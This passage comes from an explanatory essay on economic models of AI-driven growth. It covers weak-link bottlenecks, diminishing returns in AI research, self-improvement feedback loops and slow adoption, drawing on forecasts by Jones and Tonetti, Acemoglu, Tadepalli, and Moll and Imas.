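Once machines do all bottleneck work, computing power and human labour no longer limit each other. With supplementary work left out, output becomes

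Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is total computing power, H is the amount of computing it would take to replace all human workers, and A is a constant. As Q grows far beyond H, output grows at the same rate as computing power. People still earn wages, but nobody earns more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero.

This means weak links limit growth during the transition but not permanently. Restrepo still does not predict an explosion, because even when AI does science, the growth of computing power sets the pace of technological progress in his model. That conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the growth of computing power is determined outside the model. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, better ideas improve the machines and higher output funds more of them. This difference is why full automation leads to infinite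 income in their simulations but steady growth in Restrepo's model.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, criticise the same assumption. Most of the historical growth in computing power came from cheaper and better chips, but those gains have slowed. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, although the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms could make up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023 they contributed as much to language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a factor of 45 from more efficient hardware. Thompson and colleagues also note that some bottlenecks, such as rare minerals, were never human work.

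Restrepo's figures suggest that the transition could be long. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would have roughly 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. He estimates that computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and has grown another thousandfold since. At a thousandfold every 20 years, computers would need another three to five decades to match the brains' capacity. The transition would be shorter if data centres were built faster, or if AI needed less computation than a brain to do the same work.

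### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Most criticism of Jones and Tonetti concerns their use of past automation to predict the effects of AI. In a July 2026 post on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey accepts much of their framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of this change.

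McCluskey's forecast depends on robots. Jones and Tonetti list jobs they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will do better than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He argues that robot software can already learn in a fairly general way and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. If he is right, σ between human and machine tasks soon stops mattering, because no essential human tasks are left. He still expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy.

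McCluskey's evidence is stronger for office work than for physical work. He relies on tests by the research organisation METR, in which AI has completed increasingly long tasks, and on other benchmarks of mostly cognitive skills, and he asserts that the pattern will extend to physical tasks. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Neither argument is conclusive, because self-driving cars had to wait for the learning methods that McCluskey thinks changed the trend, and a test of programming ability shows little about whether a robot can rewire a house.

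Jones and Tonetti answer the charge of extrapolation with their second simulation, in which AI breaks with past trends. They describe their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. McCluskey thinks even the faster one is too slow. In that simulation, machines initially take over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and at that rate it would take 17 years to halve the number left. McCluskey expects almost all of them to be automated within a few years. Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, so the two camps disagree more about the speed of automation than about the theory.

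Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies parts of the model that would have to change. One is the assumption that new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks, because fixing them is profitable. Jones also notes in his slides that weak links are scarce and earn high returns. But companies have always had reason to automate the most expensive tasks, and the historical rate of about 2 percent a year already includes the effect of their efforts. Coey's objection therefore works only if AI makes research easier to direct than it used to be. He thinks it might, and that it might also reduce the difficulty of finding new ideas, which the model bases on the past.

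A more serious omission is that the model has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Its only loop runs through the whole economy, where ideas raise output and output pays for research. Because the model could not produce a sudden explosion in AI capability, its slow results are not evidence against one. They do bear on what would happen to output afterwards. The free-task formula implies a gain of a few percent if the explosion produced only excellent software, but it would give no limit if the explosion produced AI that could do any job, including physical ones, because no weak links would remain.

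Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input alongside people and machines. Their number would grow with investment instead of with the population. This comes close to assuming faster automation, since machines in the existing model can already replace people completely at a task. His suggestion that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together is a bigger change. In the existing model, long-run growth falls to 0.5 percent when some tasks can never be automated. If AI helped people get 3 percent better each year at the tasks they keep, long-run growth would be 3 percent instead.

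### How weak are the links?

Even if the pace of automation were known, the size of the delay would depend on σ, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of these studies gives an average of 0.3, while more recent papers find values from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these numbers are upper limits, because when wages rise, firms automate some tasks as well as shifting their spending between tasks, and the studies capture both effects. The elasticity with the set of automated tasks held fixed should be lower.

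That reasoning is sound but leaves a wide range of results. In the approximation for Φ, changing σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the result from about 1 to 1.3, which is enough for eventual explosive growth at the historical rate of automation. With σ = 0.2, it falls to about 0.9. The free-task formula is even more sensitive to σ. If 90 percent of costs become free, output rises 1.8-fold at σ = 0.2 and tenfold at σ = 0.5. Using a single σ for the entire economy is also a simplification, because people can easily do without some services when they become expensive, but not without food or electricity.

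The value could also change as production methods change. Before email, a company that wanted to send more letters needed more people to sort and carry them. Email removed that limit without automating either task. A model with a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential, seems to rule out this kind of change.

Jones and Tonetti reply that tasks should be defined broadly and that the methods of doing them can change. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A new method counts as higher productivity at the same task, and firms use whichever method is cheapest. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version of the model in which new products bring new tasks. It was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, so they left it for later work.

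This addresses the theory better than the measurement. The researchers asked ChatGPT for tasks that workers or machines performed in 1950 and still perform today. That excludes tasks that new methods have since made unnecessary, so the measured automation rate may be too low. But the list also excludes tasks that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, and some of these may be new weak links. Nobody has yet estimated which omission matters more.

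## Growth limited by diminishing returns in AI research

Even if AI took over every task in AI research, progress could still slow down. Each improvement might need so much more work than the last that even a growing number of AI systems doing the research could not maintain the pace. Human researchers have faced this problem for at least a century, and their record is the main evidence on how quickly research gets harder.

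### How fast ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working on it. They found that research productivity was falling in every area they examined.

Their best-known case is the computer chip. Since 1971, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown 35 percent a year. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated research effort by dividing the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. Effort rose 18-fold by 2014, but chips did not improve any faster, so research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. Under other ways of counting the industry's spending, productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26.

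Research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5 percent a year. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

The 18-fold figure shows that a fixed team would slow down, but it is not evidence against an explosion, because the number of AI researchers would grow with the technology they improve. Whether an explosion occurs depends on r, the number of times a technology doubles when research effort doubles. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 percent, which gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of one. For the US economy, r is only about 0.3. For crops, r is probably closer to the economy's value than to the value for chips. If yields grew by 2 percent a year, for example, while research effort grew by 5 percent, r would be 0.4.

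### The evidence for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) provides the software estimates that Eth and Davidson build on. It also tests how much researchers can learn from this kind of data, with discouraging results.

Refitting the data of Bloom and colleagues for the US economy gave an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But technology and research effort both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974. The 66 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ (duplicated effort) from β (growing difficulty). The data could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Most economists have other reasons to think research causes growth, but this dataset adds little evidence for it.

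The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose efficiency Erdil and colleagues tracked from 2013 to 2024. They estimate an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, which is below one but not significantly so. Dividing efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by research effort growth of 23 percent would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. The chip figure of 5 comes from this simpler method, but it would still be above one if it were overstated by the same factor.

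The chess data measure research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on a shared platform, so the estimate reflects the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking. If Stockfish did its own research, the fitted values, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, would imply a feedback strength E of about 0.92. Its growth would slow only gently, with the growth rate falling by less than a fifth by the time its efficiency had risen tenfold.

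For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation each, the average rate of improvement over a period of 4 to 21 years. The 90 percent range for r in linear programming is 0.2 to 3.1. For satisfiability solvers it is 1.3 to 6.9, entirely above the threshold, but that result is based on a rough guess at the rate of progress, which combines Moore's law with another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

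*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that Erdil and Besiroglu helped build, summarises these results as returns of around 1.25. This is close enough to one that the outcome depends on details of the loop that historical averages don't capture.

### From algorithms to capabilities and back

Cunningham and colleagues add those details one at a time. In their simplest model, the only feedback is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The strength of this feedback is well below one in traditional industries, and the historical estimates for AI software are also below one.

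Their next model adds the loop through AI capabilities. E is then the direct effect plus the strength of this loop, which is the product of its elasticities. Progress accelerates by itself only if E exceeds 1, so if the direct effect is −0.2, the loop's strength must exceed 1.2. With Jones's β of 3 for the whole economy, it must exceed 3.

Suppose that 1 percent better algorithms raise capabilities by 1.5 percent, that 1 percent more capability raises the flow of new algorithms by 0.6 percent, and that the direct effect is −0.2. The loop contributes 0.9, so E is 0.7. AI speeds up research in this example, but progress still slows. If AI then becomes twice as useful to researchers, the 0.6 becomes 1.2 and E rises to 1.6, even though ideas are just as hard to find as before.

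A third model includes human labour, data and several kinds of computing power. The condition for acceleration stays the same, but the elasticities can shrink when one of these inputs becomes scarce. For instance, AI might lack the judgement to choose good research questions, so people would have to supply it. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is probably still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

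### Better at AI research, not at everything else

An AI system that improves quickly at AI research may not improve quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. If the narrow capabilities are strong enough, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate whatever happens to the broad ones.

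Faster algorithmic progress accelerates broad capabilities only if enough of it carries over to them. Suppose E is 1.2, but each 1 percent improvement in algorithms reduces the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.5 percent. When algorithms are a hundred times as efficient as at the start, they are improving 2.5 times as fast, but further improvements have only a tenth of their original effect on broad capabilities. Broad capabilities are therefore growing at only a quarter of their original rate.

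This could happen because computers learn most easily when results can be checked quickly and reliably, as in making a program run faster or in much of mathematics. Running a company or treating a patient offers no such check, and the data needed to learn those skills may accumulate slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They imagine solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

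They admit that the division is too sharp. A narrow system built to raise a benchmark score might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything. In that case, a narrow acceleration would delay the broad one but not replace it.

### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall within AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes and both are necessary. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the total computing cost is the sum of the two costs:

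1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Cunningham and colleagues apply this equation to a case where AI improves only the second process. Suppose, for example, that A₁ stays at 100 and A₂ starts at 1, so the second process accounts for 99 percent of the cost. Suppose also that A₂ improves at the rate A₂^0.5 × A per year. The square root makes each percentage gain harder to find than the last, while the factor A reflects that more efficient AI does more research.

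| Years | A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Growth rate of A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 10 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 33 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.27 |
| 4.0 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.01 |

Overall efficiency at first rises faster and faster, as it would at the start of an explosion. E starts at about 1.5, and efficiency grows 25-fold in less than two years. Then the process that AI doesn't improve begins to dominate the cost. Efficiency doubles in the next few months, and after that it can double only once more, however good the process that AI does improve becomes. Overall growth starts to slow at 1.7 years, when the unimproved process still accounts for only a quarter of the cost.

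A spurt can also end because the part being improved reaches a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double the code's speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

If AI later learns to improve the neglected process too, another spurt can follow. Progress would then come in stages, fast while AI works through the problems it is good at and slower while people deal with the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where results are cheap to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new architectures, where a proper test is expensive. They consider such spurts likely but don't estimate how long one would last. In the example, the length depends almost entirely on the neglected process's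 initial share of the cost. If that share had been 10 percent instead of 1 percent, efficiency could have risen only tenfold.

### More researchers or more capable ones

Most models of the software loop treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models at OpenAI. His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

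The table shows why neither is enough alone. It uses Tadepalli's formula with an elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) of 0.5. Research output is given as a multiple of what the human staff could produce without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff | AI labour equal to 1,000 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 |
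| 99% | 11 | 926 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour adds almost nothing to research output, because people can't keep up with the other half, which becomes the weak link. When AI labour is only ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent also adds almost nothing, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks and total research can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour.

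With computing power and human staff held fixed, an explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Each has its own r, and the lower one determines whether progress eventually accelerates. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both values are high enough for an explosion, but a 7 percent lower estimate for efficiency would reverse the result.

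The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still requires people. If that were true of AI research as a whole, the recent trend would eliminate 92 percent of the remaining human work every year. That seems much too fast, probably because work that METR can set as a test is easier to automate than the rest. But with the other inputs unchanged, the capability condition would fail only if each doubling automated less than about 23 percent of the remaining work.

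Efficiency has no such margin, and the evidence on it is poor. The estimates that Tadepalli combines range from 9 percent a year, for improvements that work equally well at any scale, to 3.2-fold a year, for reductions in the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. When he draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 percent of cases. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how he chose the ranges. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of cases. This result is more robust because it doesn't depend on exactly where the threshold is.

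The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion harder. It also represents AI with better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency, which could understate what such AI would contribute.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from his experience building language models. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development and expects rapid progress for a year or more. But he thinks friction will weaken this feedback loop at every step, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

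One source of friction is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for automatically designing and tuning models, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

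Each additional agent also contributes less than the one before. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and someone has to find useful work for them. A researcher can benefit greatly from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about work that can only be partly divided. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, ten agents finish it about five times as fast as one, and ten thousand agents finish it less than ten times as fast. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem.

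Lambert also thinks company politics will slow progress slightly, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

Lambert's first point resembles the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and his second is the duplicated effort that λ represents. Historical estimates of r already include some duplication, but they come from periods when research teams grew gradually. Bloom and colleagues note that duplication is likely to be worse when research expands suddenly, as it would if a company switched on thousands of automated researchers. So Lambert may have identified a reason to expect lower returns than in the past. However, he offers no measurements, and most of his examples are of things agents cannot do yet.

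Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, rises by a roughly constant amount each time training compute doubles. Better algorithms probably have the same effect as more compute, so a straight line on this index would be consistent with exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency. Lambert's forecast rules out a sudden explosion, but it may allow progress that most people would call very fast.

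### Whether effort can outrun difficulty

Those who expect an explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that AI will increase research effort much faster than any human workforce could. Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, which was enough to keep productivity growing for most of a century. The supply of AI researchers grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software, each of which has recently grown about threefold a year.

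This reply matters even if returns stay below the threshold. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort equals chips times efficiency. In the long run, efficiency then grows at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 1.8-fold a year if r is one third, as in the wider economy, and 3.3-fold if r is one half. If r is 0.825, the estimate for chess, efficiency would eventually improve about 280-fold a year.

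Nothing could improve at that rate for long before reaching a ceiling, so the last figure is not a forecast. But it shows that the threshold of one is less sharp than it appears. When r is slightly below one and companies keep adding chips, progress can be fast enough to count as a sudden explosion, at least for a while. When r is one third, progress is slower than today's. The threshold matters in practice once the supply of chips stops growing, because progress then slows if r is below one but would keep accelerating if r is above one.

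The case for diminishing returns is therefore strong if software behaves like the economy as a whole and weak if it behaves like chess programs or chips. It also depends on how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort, and that effect is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and two of them write in a note for METR that the evidence for the various bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

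Better data could narrow the disagreement considerably. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish figures from which others could calculate that rate. They also ask the companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research.

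## Growth limited by slow adoption

Even if AI research speeds up as much as the boldest forecasts predict, the wider economy might change slowly, because a better model raises output only after firms have built products on it, trained their staff and reorganised their work. Economists who stress this delay expect capability to advance quickly and output to follow over decades. The precedent they cite most often is the electric motor.

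### Forty years of factory electrification

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had done so little for measured productivity, and looked for an answer in the history of electric power. Thomas Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until the early 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

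In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use light, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

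Owners had little reason to tear down a working factory designed around shafts, so fast-growing industries that needed new plants anyway, such as tobacco and transport equipment, switched first. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David found that the spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half of this increase.

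Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) responds to a prediction of 20 percent growth by pointing to the half-century after 1870. The world became entirely different in that period, yet growth in the economy as a whole stayed within its usual range.

Electricity is only a partial precedent for AI. Some of the 40 years were spent making electricity cheap and widely available, and AI is becoming cheaper much faster than electricity did. The time firms spent redesigning factories is more relevant to AI.

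### The productivity J-curve

Firms pay for redesign before they earn anything from it, and official statistics miss most of that cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) build a theory on this in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sales of 100. For two years, ten employees stop serving customers to redesign workflows, clean up data and train their colleagues. Sales fall to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten are building something valuable, but statisticians do not count it as investment the way they would count a new machine.

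Later, the new workflows let the same 100 people sell 130, and measured productivity rises 44 percent from its low point. This overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is a return on unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated how much unrecorded investment accompanied computer hardware and software in the United States. Including this investment raises the level of productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. This correction is large but accumulated over many years, so it could not hide a sudden explosion in growth.

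The J-curve theory is hard to test because flat productivity could mean either that the economy is at the bottom of the curve or that the technology is not much use. Telling these apart requires direct evidence that firms are paying to reorganise, which most accounts do not show separately.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, apply this history to AI. They separate three processes that run at different speeds:

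- **Methods** are new models and ways of training them. Researchers set the pace, and it can be fast because a benchmark shows within hours whether an idea worked.
- **Applications** are products built on those methods. Developers set the pace, and much of their work goes into making a model reliable enough for a particular job.
- **Adoption** is the spread of products through the economy. It depends on how quickly people change their habits, organisations change their structure, and lawmakers change the rules.

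In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and AI code editors as an example of an application. He divides adoption into an early stage, in which, for example, individuals make simple apps for themselves, and a later stage of adaptation, in which software might become extremely personalised.

The gap between a method and a useful product can be wide. One of the essay's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Because of failures like this, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades where mistakes are dangerous, and they give little weight to benchmarks and exam results as predictors of economic effects.

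The word "normal" has caused confusion. *AI as Normal Technology* also applies it to electricity and the internet, so it does not mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor published several clarifications later in 2025. In one, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), they deny that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. In another, they ask whether AI could slow science, since more papers do not necessarily mean more progress. In a guide to the original essay, they stress that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so there is time to influence both.

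A critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make the technology similar to earlier ones. The objection is fair. Dividing the process into stages explains why there is a delay but not how long it will last, and evidence from hospitals is little help in predicting how fast an advertising agency will change.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can use their own models for research without waiting for customers or, in most cases, regulators. Slow adoption would weaken the economic loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which higher output pays for more research. It would hardly affect the software loop, in which AI helps improve AI software. AI capability could therefore explode while output grows slowly.

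### Acemoglu's forecast, step by step

The best-known low forecast is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it as a working paper in 2024. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings in one part of an economy to gains in the whole. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy gains about 0.1 percent. Acemoglu estimates the effect of AI by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the average saving.

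1. AI could do or assist with tasks that account for about 20 percent of GDP.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within ten years. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of GDP.
3. AI reduces the labour cost of each such task by 27 percent on average.
4. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving per task is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent.
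5. The gain in total factor productivity is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent over the whole decade, or 0.07 percent a year.

An earlier draft gave 0.71 percent, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reported at the time, so both numbers circulate. Acemoglu then lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives diagnosing a cough and hiring the right person as examples of hard-to-learn tasks, where results are hard to check.

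The result depends heavily on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these inputs with two other sets for almost the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published one set in 2024. The other comes from Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, who built three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Anthropic published these scenarios in 2026, and the table shows the lowest and highest.

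| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

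(A fall of 0.80 on the logarithmic scale means that the cost drops by 55 percent.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, though none of their assumptions is extreme. They assume an exposed share three times as high, a profitable share about twice as high, and a cost saving one and a half times as high. *Forecasts of AI Growth* (2025), a collection by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists a still higher forecast from Goldman Sachs of an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year after widespread adoption. Goldman compares this to the boost from the electric motor and the personal computer.

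As of late 2026, several of Acemoglu's inputs are based on an earlier generation of AI. The 20 percent came from ratings of what language models could do in 2023. The 27 percent came from experiments in which people used early chatbots to write texts or answer customers, before AI could work for hours on its own. The 23 percent is the weakest input because it came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system tailored to one task. By contrast, a general language model's development cost is spread over millions of users.

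These changes all suggest a higher result, but how much of the possible use firms will adopt within ten years is still a forecast. Korinek and colleagues still set both exposure and use at 20 percent in their modest scenario.

A more lasting problem is that the formula adds up savings on existing tasks, which works well for small changes and badly for large ones. Even if every task were exposed and AI did them all for free, the formula would give a gain of only 53.5 percent, so it can't be used to rule out an explosion. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the related criticism that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on science in one sentence as unlikely to matter within ten years, although the feedback from research into further research might be the largest effect of all.

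Acemoglu has since acknowledged that current models undoubtedly have impressive capabilities, but he now questions whether AI companies are creating superintelligence or a "distorted intelligence". *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints his questions with replies.

### A capabilities explosion with 4 to 5 percent growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that the capabilities explosion predicted by technologists is already happening and will continue. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they insist that this is not a forecast.

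They recommend thinking about levels first, by asking how many times richer people will be in 15 years, and then calculating the growth rate that implies. The table extends their arithmetic to other periods.

| Total increase in income | Over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.7% a year | 1.2% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 2 times | 14.9% a year | 4.7% a year | 1.7% a year |
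| 10 times | 58% a year | 16.6% a year | 5.9% a year |

Income doubles in 15 years if it grows by just 4.7 percent a year, though most people would regard that change as enormous. At 16.6 percent a year, income would be ten times as high after 15 years and a hundred times as high after 30. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for income to double within the same 15 years.

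The exercise helps catch careless predictions, but it can't settle the question. People judge what is plausible from their experience of 2 percent growth, and the dispute is over whether that rate will continue.

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can produce an explosion. Normally, each additional machine adds less to output than the last because there are only so many workers to use it. If machines can replace the workers, this limit disappears and

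growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

A hypothetical economy saves 25 percent of its income, each dollar of its capital produces 60 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of its capital wears out annually. It therefore grows by 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 10 percent a year. The paper lists five assumptions that such predictions need and expresses doubt that all of them will hold.

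For growth to be explosive, automation must be fast and cover the whole economy. The slow adoption of the electric motor is most relevant to this condition, because machines would have to replace workers on building sites and in hospitals as well as in software companies.

People must also keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. If they spend the savings on something else, weak links limit growth. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and relational goods as examples. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes relational goods as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved, such as a ballet performance. Patel asks whether people serving other people could ever be a big part of an economy in which machines do everything else.

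The third assumption is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford, who argues that the people who lose their jobs to machines are also the customers. For total demand to fall short, the owners of the machines would have to neither spend nor invest their extra income, which seems possible but unlikely to last. The effect of investment is easier to show. If the saving rate in the example drops from 25 to 15 percent, growth drops from 10 to 4 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives a similar spread, with growth of 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year depending on how saving responds.

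Explosive growth also requires that AI not cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the new value, a risk that Jones raises too, and that automated research make technology grow explosively. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano gives a reason to doubt the second condition. However many cancer drugs AI invents, each still needs years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

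Moll and Imas seem to overstate their case when they claim that double-digit growth requires all five assumptions. The invented economy above reaches 10 percent growth without automated research because machines replace workers everywhere. This result fits the conclusion of Trammell and Korinek's survey. The case for 4 to 5 percent growth therefore depends mostly on the first two assumptions and how long each takes to come true.

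GDP might also miss some of the gains. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries and over time, but poorly across possible futures with different technologies. Life could change a great deal while measured growth stayed below 10 percent.

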